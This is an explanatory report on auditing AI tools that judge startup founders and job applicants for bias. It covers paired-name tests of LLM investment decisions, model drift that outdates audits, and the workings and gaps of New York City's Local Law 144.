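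| Tool | What it predicts | Records | Biases tested | Results by founder group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DealsFlow | Write-offs and returns | 243 investments by one British fund manager | Hindsight and unresolved outcomes | None |
| VCBench | A sale or stock market listing above $500 million, or more than $500 million raised | 9,000 US founder profiles from LinkedIn and the startup database Crunchbase | Whether models can recognise the founder | None |
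| SSFF | A valuation above $500 million | LinkedIn profiles and Crunchbase data, with 50 startups in the final test | Predicting success too often | None |
| Fused model | New funding, a sale or a stock market listing within five years | 20,172 US startups on Crunchbase | None, though results are split by sector, age and length of description | None |

None of the four papers explains why it left out a test by group. They are examples, not a survey of the field, and VCBench and SSFF share two authors.

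### What anonymising leaves in a profile

Chen and colleagues anonymised the VCBench profiles to stop models from recognising a founder and recalling how the company turned out. They removed locations, dates and the names of people and companies. They replaced exact job dates with ranges of years and grouped the industries into 61 clusters. They kept degrees, fields of study, job titles, employer sizes, the university's position in the QS world ranking and any earlier company the founder had sold or taken public.

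They then asked two models to identify 300 successful founders. Without web access, DeepSeek-R1 identified 17.2% from the original profiles and 1.3% from the final ones. With web access, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell from 77.0% to 15.1%. Recognising founders seems to improve accuracy considerably. When GPT-4o read profiles that hid only the founder's name, 46% of the founders it picked had succeeded, compared with 29% for the anonymised profiles. Chen and colleagues suspect that recognition explains most of the difference, although the fuller profiles also contained more information about each founder.

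The anonymised profiles still contain proxies. They omit the name of a historically Black college, for example, but keep its rank or lack of one. Seniority and employer size reflect whom earlier employers hired and promoted, and a founder's previous company sale or stock market listing often depended on whether investors were willing to back them.

Anonymising the profiles also prevents outsiders from testing the models by group, because the published versions don't include gender or race, and only people with the original records could add them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that under-represented groups are more likely to be missing from LinkedIn and Crunchbase or to have inconsistent records there, but they don't measure how well the models perform for these groups.

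Some of the remaining proxies predict success much better than others. *When Career Data Runs Out* (Ihlamur, 2026) analysed the 4,500 public VCBench profiles. Founders who had previously sold or listed one company succeeded 22.8% of the time and those who had done so twice succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 8.5% for those who had never done so. University prestige alone was a weak predictor. Among the founders the model predicted would succeed, those who failed had more prestigious degrees on average than those who succeeded. A fund that rewards prestigious degrees may therefore disadvantage founders who couldn't afford such a university, and still not choose better companies.

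Ihlamur tried more than 120 variations of a conventional statistical model. On the private half of the data, the final version picked 224 founders, 73 of whom succeeded, and missed 332 of the 405 successful founders. In an earlier check, 68 of 81 successful founders had no previous sale or listing, and nothing else in their profiles clearly distinguished them from founders who failed. A test of equal opportunity would show whether the missed founders come disproportionately from one group. That seems possible, because a model that relies on earlier sales and listings will miss more successes in any group that investors used to neglect.

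### Bias as too much optimism

Wang and colleagues tested for one bias, the tendency of language models to expect too many startups to succeed. Of the 50 startups in their sample, 10 had succeeded, but GPT-4o predicted success for 47. The best version of SSFF predicted success for 33 and was correct for half of the 50, whereas predicting failure for every startup would have been correct for 80%.

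SSFF favours certain backgrounds. GPT-4 sorts founders into five levels, using criteria that venture capitalists helped to write. The lowest level is for recent graduates, dropouts and people with few connections to the technology industry. The criteria for higher levels mention employers such as Google and McKinsey, "top-tier institutions" and senior roles at well-known technology companies. The top level is for people who have already built a very large business.

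The prompt for one of the final predictions gives the model the success rate for founders at each level, from 24% at the lowest to 92% at the highest. These rates come from a sample in which half the startups had succeeded. Among level-four founders, 67% succeeded in that sample, but the same pattern would give about 34% in the 50-startup test, where only one startup in five had succeeded. The inflated rates could contribute to the excessive optimism that SSFF was supposed to correct, and they help founders with impressive careers most. Comparing the predictions by gender and race would show whether that advantage also differs between those groups.

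### When success means more funding

To avoid using hindsight, Maarouf and colleagues took Crunchbase profiles as they stood at the end of 2015 and predicted what happened to the startups from 2016 to 2020. The fused model had an AUC of 0.83, but new funding accounted for about 90% of the successes, so the model mostly predicted which startups investors would back.

If investors favour men, a model can become more accurate by scoring men higher. *Are Investors Biased Against Women?* (Färber and Klein, 2021) found that European startups with a higher share of female founders raised less money. *The Science of Startups* (2023) reports a statistical model in which having male founders increased a startup's chance of success, and attributes this mainly to gender bias in venture funding. Comparing the fused model's accuracy for men and women might not reveal the problem, because the outcomes used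 to measure accuracy would also be biased. Comparing selection rates would at least show a gap that needed explaining.

Maarouf and colleagues had the data to compare results by founders' gender, since the model's inputs included the numbers of male and female founders. They split their results by business sector, startup age, type of success and length of description, but not by gender. They warn that language models can carry social biases that might disadvantage some startups, but leave the problem to future research. *Investors Embrace Gender Diversity, Not Female CEOs* (2021) had already examined how far machine learning could perpetuate or amplify gender bias in venture capital, using models built from founders' characteristics.

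The fused model also favours startups with a LinkedIn link in their profile. About 84% of the successful startups had one, compared with 62% of the others. The link may partly reflect how seriously the founders were pursuing the business, but favouring visible startups raises the same concern as DealsFlow's preference for public evidence.

Lending research shows that testing a model by group is practical. *Crowd, Lending, Machine, and Bias* (2020) reports that a model for choosing loans would have funded 60.1% of women and 75.1% of men, an impact ratio of 0.80. Among applicants it should have funded, it selected 71.2% of the women and 81.1% of the men, so it also failed the equal opportunity criterion. After the researchers corrected the model, it would have funded 69.1% of women and 69.3% of men, while its AUC fell only from 0.717 to 0.700. The gender test used 1,918 cases, and the researchers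 had no direct record of anyone's gender.

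## The same founder test repeated over thirteen months: how an audit goes out of date

The developers in the previous section did not report results by founder group, but an outsider can run a paired test without a fund's records. Mika Facchini of the Technical University of Munich ran one in September 2025 and repeated it in September and October 2026 to see how long an audit's results stay true. By the second round, Google and Mistral had each retired one of the four original models, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek's from the service Facchini used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under its old name, and its pattern of bias had changed.

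### One pitch and 216 founders

In the main test in *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), each model received a short pitch for an AI language-learning tool with a working prototype and some early users. The prompt told the model to act as an experienced venture capitalist, decide whether to invest, and name an amount in euros. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university changed.

The test used a factorial design, covering every combination of the features under study. The names signalled two genders and six origins (White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish and Roma), with three names for each combination. The elite universities were Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua, and their less prestigious counterparts in the same countries were Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology.

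2 genders × 6 origins × 3 names × 6 universities = 216 founders

Each model judged every founder 25 times because its answers could vary between calls (single requests to the model). Each run had 5,400 calls, half with an elite university and half without. Every name appeared equally often with every university, so names could not explain a difference in results between the two halves. The same calls also allowed comparisons by gender and origin.

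Facchini tested four models in the first round and six in the second. In October 2026, six models judged the original pitch and five pitches from other industries, which brought the total to 248,400 calls.

### What Cohen's d measures

Models differ in how much money they give out, so Facchini reports most gaps as Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (average amount for elite founders − average amount for others) / standard deviation

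In September 2025, GPT-4.1 gave elite founders €16,950 more on average than the others, a difference of about 15%, with rejected founders counted as receiving zero. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the amounts vary within the groups, was roughly €36,000. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives *d*, which was 0.47. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. If the amounts followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen elite founder would get more than one from the other group about 63% of the time.

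The gap in money and *d* can move in opposite directions. Between Mistral's old model and its successor, the elite gap fell from €24,084 to €19,691, but *d* rose from 0.23 to 0.51. The new model's amounts varied much less, with a standard deviation of €39,000 instead of €106,000, so a smaller gap produced a larger *d*. If an audit reported only *d*, the bias would appear to have doubled.

### A premium in every run

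Elite founders got more money in all 16 runs on the language-learning pitch. The table gives *d* for this premium.

| Model | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, then 3.7 Flash, then 3.8 Flash | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, then V4-Pro | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Mistral Large 2411, then 2512 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
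| Claude Fable 5.1 | not tested | 0.71 | 0.88 |

Women also got more than men in all 16 runs, with a *d* between 0.07 and 0.54. Most of the hiring tests on recent models also found a difference in favor of women.

The elite premium also appeared with pitches other than the language-learning one. Across all six pitches, it was statistically significant in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, and the three exceptions all came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Its size varied by pitch, and for Mistral's model the largest premium was 2.7 times the smallest. An auditor who tests only one pitch may therefore learn the direction of a bias but not its size for other companies.

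### What changed under an unchanged name

For GPT-4.1, Facchini compared nine effects in September 2025 with the same effects in September 2026. They were the premiums for elite universities and for women, the gaps between White American names and names from each of the other five origins, and the gaps between American universities and Chinese or British ones. Taken together, the nine effects changed by more than chance would plausibly produce (*p* = 0.005).

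The elite premium fell from 0.47 to 0.37. A premium for French names over White American ones fell from 0.30 to zero, and the penalties for Chinese and British universities shrank by more than half. Facchini's prompts were exactly the same in both rounds, so a change in wording cannot explain the difference.

None of the nine changes was individually significant once Facchini treated the founder's name as the unit of observation and corrected for the number of tests. The Holm correction multiplies the smallest *p*-value by nine, the next smallest by eight, and so on. It raised the *p*-value from 0.015 to about 0.13 for French names and from 0.084 to 0.585 for the elite premium. Several modest changes can be unlikely to occur together by chance even when any one of them could. However, the joint result comes from a standard F-test, which can reject the null hypothesis too often with only a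 few dozen names. The tests of single effects used a resampling method designed for that problem.

The repeated test did not confirm that the elite premium fell, but this is also only weak evidence that the premium stayed the same. At the level of names, the design could reliably detect only changes in *d* of about 0.18 or more, so it would usually miss a real fall of 0.10.

### Why 5,400 calls are not 5,400 observations

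If Facchini had treated every call as independent, the falls in both the elite premium and the French premium would have been significant after correction. But each run used only 36 names, and each name appeared in 150 calls. If a model responds well to "Marie Martin", perhaps because of a well-known person with that name, all 150 calls with that name share the advantage. More calls would measure the model's response to that name more precisely, but they would reveal little about how it responds to other French women.

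The chance error in a comparison of two origins therefore has two sources:

standard error of the gap = √[(2/*m*)(*s*² + *e*²/*n*)]

Here *m* is the number of names per origin, *n* the number of calls per name, *s* the variation between names and *e* the variation between calls. Facchini's figures for GPT-4.1 in 2025 imply an *s* of about €3,800 and an *e* of about €33,000. The table shows the formula's results for three ways of comparing two origins.

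| Names per origin | Calls per name | Total calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 150 | 1,800 | €2,700 |
| 6 | 1,500 | 18,000 | €2,200 |
| 60 | 15 | 1,800 | €1,700 |

Using ten times as many names with the same total number of calls reduces the error more than making ten times as many calls with the same names. An auditor who ignored the variation between names in the first design would report a standard error of about €1,600, and could mistake a quirk of a few names for bias against a whole group.

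Facchini generated the names with ChatGPT and did not check whether people associate them with the intended origins. In 13 of the 16 runs, leaving out a single name reversed at least one of the smaller gaps between origins. The results by origin are therefore much less reliable than the elite premium.

The elite comparison is more reliable because every name appeared with both kinds of university, which made each name its own control. In 14 of the 16 runs, the premium was positive for at least 34 of the 36 names. But there were only three pairs of universities, and the statistical tests do not account for differences between the pairs. GPT-4.1's premium for Harvard over Utah fell from €29,269 to €17,629 in a year, while its premiums for Oxford over Sussex and Tsinghua over Harbin hardly changed. The apparent drop in the model's reward for elite education may therefore reflect only a change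 in how it treats two American universities.

### When the bias moves to another decision

DeepSeek's models show how a new version can make an old audit misleading. V3.1 funded about 62% of elite founders and 56% of the others, a gap of 7 percentage points. Its successor, V4-Pro, funded about 91% and 57%, a gap of 33 points. But among the founders who got money, elite founders' advantage fell from €30,435 to €9,403.

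The ratio of the two funding rates, calculated like an impact ratio, fell from 0.89 to 0.63, and the average elite gap, with rejected founders counted as zero, more than doubled to €75,055. An auditor who looked only at the size of investments would instead conclude that the bias had shrunk by two-thirds. The decision to fund and the amount invested therefore need separate tests, as do shortlisting and salary offers.

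This was the only change in the elite premium between an old model and its successor that remained statistically significant after Facchini corrected for all the comparisons. Because the two DeepSeek tests were a year apart, some of the difference could come from changes in how the companies served the models. Facchini could compare old and new models on the same day only for OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol's elite premium was almost twice GPT-4.1's in euros, but that difference was not significant after correction.

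### Drift, replacement or instability

Facchini distinguishes two ways a provider can make an audit obsolete. In version drift, the model stays the same but the provider changes how it runs, for example by adding a safety filter or altering the default settings. In product drift, the provider retires the model or replaces it with another.

The experiment cannot show which of these changed GPT-4.1. According to OpenAI's documentation, changes to its infrastructure a few times a year can alter a model's output, but a customer could not tell such a change from an unannounced replacement of the model. Facchini's 2025 records also lack the label identifying which model answered, so the evidence that it was GPT-4.1 is the saved program that made the requests.

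A third possibility is that the models' answers normally vary over time. GPT-4.1's elite premium was fairly steady over the five weeks between the last two rounds, but it had changed about ten times as much over the preceding year. Other models were less steady. Claude Fable 5.1's premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in those five weeks, and the share of its answers that were exactly €420,000 rose from 5% to 28%, although Facchini's settings and the model's reported name stayed the same. GPT-5.6 Sol's premium rose from 0.27 in the first half of one run to 0.42 in the second. Facchini retested each model only once after a short interval, which is not enough to measure its normal variation.

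Facchini developed the hypotheses about drift after collecting the first two rounds of data, so those rounds can illustrate the hypotheses but not test them independently. Facchini did predict, before collecting the relevant data, that the elite premium would appear with other pitches. The stronger evidence that audits go out of date is that three of the four original models were no longer available to audit.

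### Is an elite-education premium unfair?

Education is not a protected trait, and Facchini does not claim that the premium is unfair. If graduates of elite universities build more successful companies, a fund has a reason to favour them. The dispute is over how large an advantage the evidence justifies.

Lyonnet and Stern (2025), in *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices*, compared investors' choices with companies' predicted performance, using data on 121,936 French companies founded between 1998 and 2010. They trained a statistical model on the first three cohorts of founders and used it to predict how companies in the last cohort would perform. Founders from elite schools succeeded more often, but investors favoured them about three times as much as their predicted chance of a successful exit, such as a sale of the company, would justify. Investors also gave too much weight to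 founders being male or based in Paris.

Lyonnet and Stern attribute this to a stereotype with some truth in it. Suppose that 5% of all founders attended elite schools, but 40% of the founders of very successful companies did. If one company in 1,000 becomes very successful, a founder from an elite school has a 0.8% chance of building one, eight times the average. An investor who thinks mostly about the famous successes will notice the 40% and forget that more than 99% of founders from elite schools don't build a very successful company.

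The French study's main weakness is that its data do not show which founders asked for venture capital, or what investors learned in meetings. *Venture Capital Start-up Selection* (Jang and Kaplan, 2025) also criticizes the lack of data on who sought funding, and avoids the problem by using one Chicago fund's records of more than 8,000 companies it considered. The fund scored 366 of them on team, market, product and prospects for later funding or a sale. A high team score predicted that a company would raise at least $1 million, but not that it would raise more than $10 million or survive. Market and product scores predicted these later outcomes better.

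The team score covered founders' skills, experience and passion, so it is weak evidence about degrees, and the results come from one fund. The results are still a reason to test the double weight that DealsFlow gives to founders. If founders' appeal mainly helps a company raise its first money, a tool that rewards that appeal may have the same fault as the fused model.

Chicago Booth's *How Startup Investors Could Back More Winners* reports researcher Diag Davenport's more dramatic estimate that up to half of venture investments were "predictably bad" because investors relied too heavily on founders' backgrounds. Jang and Kaplan object that Davenport's database describes companies as they are now, which raises the same look-ahead problem as the DealsFlow test.

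A degree can also be a proxy for connections. *Alumni Networks in Venture Capital Financing* (Garfinkel, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the founder and investor went to the same university in one-third of venture deals, and that investors put more money into founders from their own university. Some of this preference may reflect useful knowledge, since an investor can ask former classmates about a founder, but a language model that learned the preference from text about past investments can't do that.

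The effect on protected groups depends on how many founders in each group have elite degrees. If half the founders in one group and a fifth in another had them, and their pitches were otherwise equal, DeepSeek V4-Pro would fund about 74% of the first group and 64% of the second. The impact ratio would be 0.86, above the four-fifths threshold despite the very large premium for elite degrees. The ratio would be lower for a tool that funded few founders without elite degrees.

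Facchini's founders are invented and have no future results, so the experiment cannot show what their degrees should be worth. But for the same founders and pitch, the average elite gap in September 2026 ranged from about €13,000 with GPT-4.1 to €75,000 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Even if some premium is justified, these models cannot all apply the right one. A fund that wants to reward elite education should decide how much, and on what evidence, instead of accepting its current model's premium.

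### Ranked last less often, but no likelier to win

Facchini found that women got more money, but a model may not help them when pitches compete. *Bias In, Symbolic Compliance Out?* (Botelho and Wang, 2026) collected 26,000 evaluations in which OpenAI's GPT models judged identical pitches with different founder names. The models did not systematically score minority founders lower, and they ranked them last less often, but they were no more likely to rank them first.

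If a fund backs only the best pitch in each batch, a founder who moves from last place to second last still gets no money. An auditor who compared average ranks would record such moves by minority founders as an improvement. The audit should instead measure whether founders' pitches are selected.

Botelho and Wang also gave GPT a simulated opinion from a biased human and asked for its own evaluation. GPT corrected the bias more readily when the opinion openly mentioned the founder's identity than when it was worded as neutral criticism of the business. Even then, the corrections were limited. A fund that asks a model to check its analysts' notes should not expect it to catch prejudice worded as a concern about the market.

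Botelho and Wang call this pattern symbolic compliance, meaning that the models suppress open discrimination without changing how they judge. This is an interpretation of the models' answers, because the experiment did not examine their internal workings. The experiment also covered only one provider's models at one point in time, so Facchini's warning that audits go out of date applies here too.

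### How real investors respond to the same signals

Real investors are not a simple standard of comparison. In the best-known field experiment, *Gender, Race, and Entrepreneurship*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2025) sent 80,000 emails pitching promising but fictitious startups to 28,000 venture capitalists and angels, who invest their own money. Women received 9% more interested replies than men with the same pitch, and founders with Asian names received 6% more than those with white names.

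These are relative differences between small numbers. In the 2019 version of Gornall and Strebulaev's paper, the rates are 4.5% for women and 4.1% for men. Unlike Facchini, Gornall and Strebulaev had 100 people check the names, and they dropped surnames that too many of the checkers misread. They used no Black names, partly because they doubted that investors would recognise the names as Black. All the fictitious founders were students at prestigious universities, which the researchers expected to attract more replies, so the experiment didn't measure an elite premium among human investors that could be compared with the models'.

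The emails also tested only the first contact. Gornall and Strebulaev point out that investors in 2017 put $35 into startups founded by men for every dollar they put into those founded by women. If investors are biased, the bias may appear later, for example in meetings.

*Discrimination in the Venture Capital Industry* (Zhang, 2020) offers another explanation, which is that strong startups rarely rely on unsolicited emails, so an email experiment mostly shows how investors treat weak ones. In Zhang's own email experiment with more than 17,000 investors, using the names of women and Asian founders raised the open rate by about 1%. He also asked investors to rate invented startup profiles, promising that honest ratings would help match them with real companies. The ratings showed no overall discrimination against women or Asian founders. But investors marked down women's startups towards the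 end of the session, when they were tired, and the penalty was concentrated among the most attractive startups.

The rating experiment had few investors, so the reversal between weak and strong startups needs confirmation. It still points to a gap in the tests of language models, because Facchini varied the industry of the pitch but not its quality. A model that favours women with average pitches might not favour women with the few pitches strong enough to receive money.

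### Who decides when an audit expires

New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit for a year. Facchini examined the documentation and contracts of five providers and the host Together AI, and found that none promised a year's notice before changing or withdrawing a model. The table compares their stated notice periods for standard models with what happened to the models in the study.

| Company | Stated notice | What happened |
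|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months' notice before shutting down GPT-4.1 in January 2027 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months' notice before retiring Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 still active |
| Google | None | About 3.5 months' notice for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Withdrew DeepSeek-V3.1 in May 2026, with only the removal date on record |

OpenAI and Mistral gave half the notice that their own policies specify, although OpenAI's policy allows shorter periods for safety or compliance reasons. None of the contracts guarantees that a model will stay stable. Most of the notice periods appear only in documentation that the companies can edit at any time.

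A provider can replace a model soon after an audit. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash in August 2026, Facchini tested it on 14 September, and on 8 October Google began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A fund that had audited the older model when Facchini did would have been using a different one less than four weeks later, without changing its own software. Google announced the switch on a web page, but the model's answers did not mention it.

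Facchini proposes that every response include a version record listing the model name the customer requested, the model that answered and a fingerprint. The fingerprint is a code that changes when the provider alters the system. The fund or employer would store this record along with the exact prompt and the rules for the answer. A retirement notice, a redirect or a new fingerprint would trigger a fresh audit, whatever the date of the last one. Laws or contracts would require providers to announce such changes in advance.

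These triggers would catch announced replacements such as Google's but could miss unannounced changes. Claude Fable 5.1's premium, for example, grew while its reported name stayed the same. A deployer can guard against this by running a fixed set of test cases at regular intervals, as well as after every announced change. The test has to be large, since even Facchini's 5,400 calls could not reliably detect a fall of 0.10 at the level of names. A monthly test with a few dozen pitches would reveal only drastic changes.

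Facchini also suggests auditing a provider's successive models as a class, because the elite premium persisted from one generation to the next. A fund could use such an audit to anticipate a new model's biases, but the size of the premium varied too much for an old measurement to replace a new test. A deployer that wants an audit to last can instead run a model with public weights on its own computers, where the model changes only when the deployer changes it.

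## New York City's Local Law 144: what a compulsory audit achieved

New York City's one-year limit on bias audits comes from Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in 2021 and the city began to enforce on 5 July 2023. It was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Its supporters expected published results to push employers and vendors towards fairer tools. Employers and vendors have since published more than a hundred audits, but nobody can tell whether the law has reduced discrimination.

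### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to hiring and promotion, so it doesn't cover a fund that screens founders. The job must be based at an office in the city at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to one. Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a covered tool produces a "simplified output", such as a score, category or ranking, and a computer must have determined at least some of the inputs and their weights. A language model that rates résumés fits this description, but one that only summarises them for a recruiter probably doesn't, even though summaries can also change with the applicant's name.

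The output must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. It does so if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those made by a person. For example, the law applies if an employer ranks applicants by a combined mark in which the tool's score counts for 40% and experience and education for 30% each. It wouldn't apply to the same tool if all three counted equally.

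The employer decides whether its tool meets this test, and nobody has to approve the decision. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts who worked with the law. Those who knew how the city drafted the law said that vendors and large employers had lobbied for a narrow definition. Groves and colleagues conclude that most companies came to consider their tools exempt.

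### What a covered employer has to do

An employer must have an independent auditor audit a covered tool before using it and every year after that. The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for, or have a financial interest in, the employer or the vendor. The city does not license auditors. Some employers had another department of their own company do an early audit and called it independent, which the rule does not allow. A new audit is required only after a year, so replacing the underlying language model sooner does not by itself require one.

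The employer must then publish a summary of the audit in the jobs section of its website, with the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and their results. It does not have to send the audit to the city. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and which characteristics the tool will assess. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process if one is available, but the employer does not have to offer one.

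Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that the law does not say whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job posting. A single violation fined at the highest rate every day for a year would cost $547,500.

### Two ways to calculate the impact ratio

For a tool that passes or rejects applicants, the auditor calculates impact ratios from selection rates by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by each combination of sex with race and ethnicity.

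Many tools give a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group above that median. The impact ratio divides this by the scoring rate of the highest-scoring group. In this invented example, a tool scores 200 applicants:

| Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
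| 80 to 100 | 20 | 8 |
| 60 to 79 | 35 | 37 |
| Below 60 | 45 | 55 |

Half of the applicants scored 60 or more, so the median is just below 60. The scoring rates are 55% for group A and 45% for group B, so the impact ratio is 0.82. But if the employer interviews only applicants who scored 80 or more, it selects 20% of group A and 8% of group B, a ratio of 0.40. The employer could publish the 0.82 and comply with the law, because the rule does not require the ratio at the employer's cut-off.

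### What the law does not require

The law requires auditors to cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not age, disability or the tool's validity. The department's rule illustrates the calculation for scores with an imaginary tool that rates "culture fit". In the example, 3 of 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, so the impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33. Local Law 144 would let the employer publish that figure and keep using the tool, because it sets no passing threshold. The department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), its official answers to common questions, confirms that the law doesn't require employers to act on any result. A bad ratio could still lead to a claim under federal, state or city discrimination laws.

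### What 391 employers published

Wright and colleagues carried out the main early check on compliance. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers then checked the findings and wrote to the employers. Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Among the 267 advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

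The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent by email. They also had trouble locating the documents, so they may have missed audits that some employers had posted.

Outsiders can't tell whether the 95% of employers with no audit on their websites broke the law. An employer might not be using a covered tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that its tool is exempt. It might still be looking for an auditor, or it might have an audit that it has hidden or chosen not to publish. Only some of these cases are violations. Wright and colleagues call this situation null compliance, meaning that a missing audit cannot count as a violation because outsiders don't know whether the law applied.

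The compliance rate is unknown because the public record does not show how many of the 267 employers with jobs in the city used a covered tool. Fourteen published audits, which would be full compliance if only those 14 used such a tool, but 7% if 200 did. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

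### Why the published ratios looked good

Excluding duplicates, the 18 audits came to 13 reports, and only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but auditors who spoke to Groves and colleagues said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had posted a report with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories but removed it before the Cornell search began.

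Selective publication can greatly skew the public audits. Suppose 100 employers audit their tools and half of them find a ratio below 0.8. If 45 of the 50 with good results publish them, but only 5 of the 50 with bad results do, 90% of the public audits look good. Employers have a reason to withhold bad results, since a low ratio could help someone who sues them. Wright and colleagues stress that their data fit this explanation but cannot prove it.

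In a larger study, *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 in all, from 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This looks worse than the earlier figure partly because one low ratio is enough to put a whole audit in the 53%, and a report in the first study had about 30 ratios on average. When Gerchick and colleagues counted the breakdowns by sex, by race and by both together as separate sets of results, 23% of the sets had a ratio below 0.8, and none of those were breakdowns by sex alone.

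Even this collection covers only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Its reports are also hard to track from year to year. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some employers or auditors had replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address.

### Applicants of unknown race or sex

In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The law requires auditors to report how many such applicants there are, but it doesn't require them to consider how these applicants might change the result.

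Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much they could. If a tool selected *s* of a group's *n* known applicants, and *x* applicants are of unknown race, the group's true selection rate must lie between

*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

The lower limit on a group's impact ratio assumes that all applicants whose group is unknown belong to that group and that the tool rejected them, while the upper limit assumes that it selected them all. Suppose a tool selected 90 of 200 known Black applicants (45%), the most selected group has a rate of 50%, and another 100 applicants are of unknown race. The published impact ratio is 0.90, but if the most selected group's rate stays at 50%, the limits are 0.60 and 1.27.

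By this method, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure fell to 28%.

An auditor can narrow the range without collecting more data, because the tool's decisions about the unknown applicants are on record. If the tool selected 48 of the 100 in the example, at most 52 of them can be Black applicants it rejected, and the lower limit rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The law does not require audits to report results for people of unknown race or sex, but Gerchick and colleagues recommend it.

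The department forbids auditors to infer missing demographic data, but Groves and colleagues heard that some did so anyway, guessing applicants' race or gender from their names. One client had no data on gender and assumed an even split because the US population is about half female. Other clients believed that a tool could not be biased if they had never collected data on ethnicity or gender.

### Data from other employers, or from no applicants at all

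An employer may rely on an audit that pools data from many users of the same tool only if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The other employers don't have to have hired for similar jobs. Pooled rates can hide severe gaps in individual jobs, as the pymetrics records showed. An employer that supplied 500 of the million records in an audit could publish a ratio that reveals almost nothing about its own hiring.

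Gerchick and colleagues found signs of this in audits of tools from the vendor HireVue. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to include results from the same analysis, although the reports contained no mention of this. In 62% of all the audits, the researchers could not tell which job the employer used the tool for.

An auditor may use test data if there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit. The department has not defined statistical significance and sets no standard for test data. About 16% of the reports used test data. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which gives every group the same expected result and does not test the tool.

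Real data can be unrepresentative too. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), whose auditing firm, Eticas, built software for these audits, suspected from the mix of groups in some published reports that the applicants were not from New York. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, they recommend that audits use only the past 12 months of data from hiring relevant to the city. The department allows employers to limit the data by period or region, and asks them to explain why.

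### Groups too small to count

An auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because small samples produce erratic ratios. A minimum number of people would be a better threshold than a percentage. In an audit of 200 applicants, a group of four reaches 2%, so the auditor can't leave it out under this rule, even though it is a very small sample. In a pooled audit of a million, the auditor could leave out a group of 19,000, which is large enough for a very precise estimate.

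The threshold mostly affects groups that are also small in the population. Wright and colleagues found that reports omitted 20% of impact ratios because of it, mostly those of Indigenous groups. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino cite census figures in which Native American women are 0.11% of New York's population and women of two or more races are 1.83%. If applicants matched the city's population, auditors could leave both groups out every year. The summary must still give an excluded group's number of applicants and its selection or scoring rate. A reader could use these to work out the missing ratio, but only if the auditor follows that part of the rule.

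Auditors also disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Under the rule, the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate, so no ratio can exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits had a ratio above 1, generally because of this disagreement. If an auditor excludes a small group with the highest rate from the comparison, every other group's ratio goes up.

### Getting data from the vendor

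The law puts the whole duty on the employer, but the vendor usually holds the data and controls the software. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that getting vendors to cooperate was among the biggest obstacles, and that the audit team had to be "kind of aggressive" to get what it needed. Others said confidentiality agreements between clients and vendors had blocked access. Cen and Alur note that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

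Auditors also depend on the honesty of the firms they audit. The same auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows of data that "would give stellar results". Galdon Clavell and González Sendino propose that regulators fully repeat a small share of audits, running the system alongside its developers and auditors. Even a few checks could deter cheating, because no firm would know in advance whether regulators would repeat its audit.

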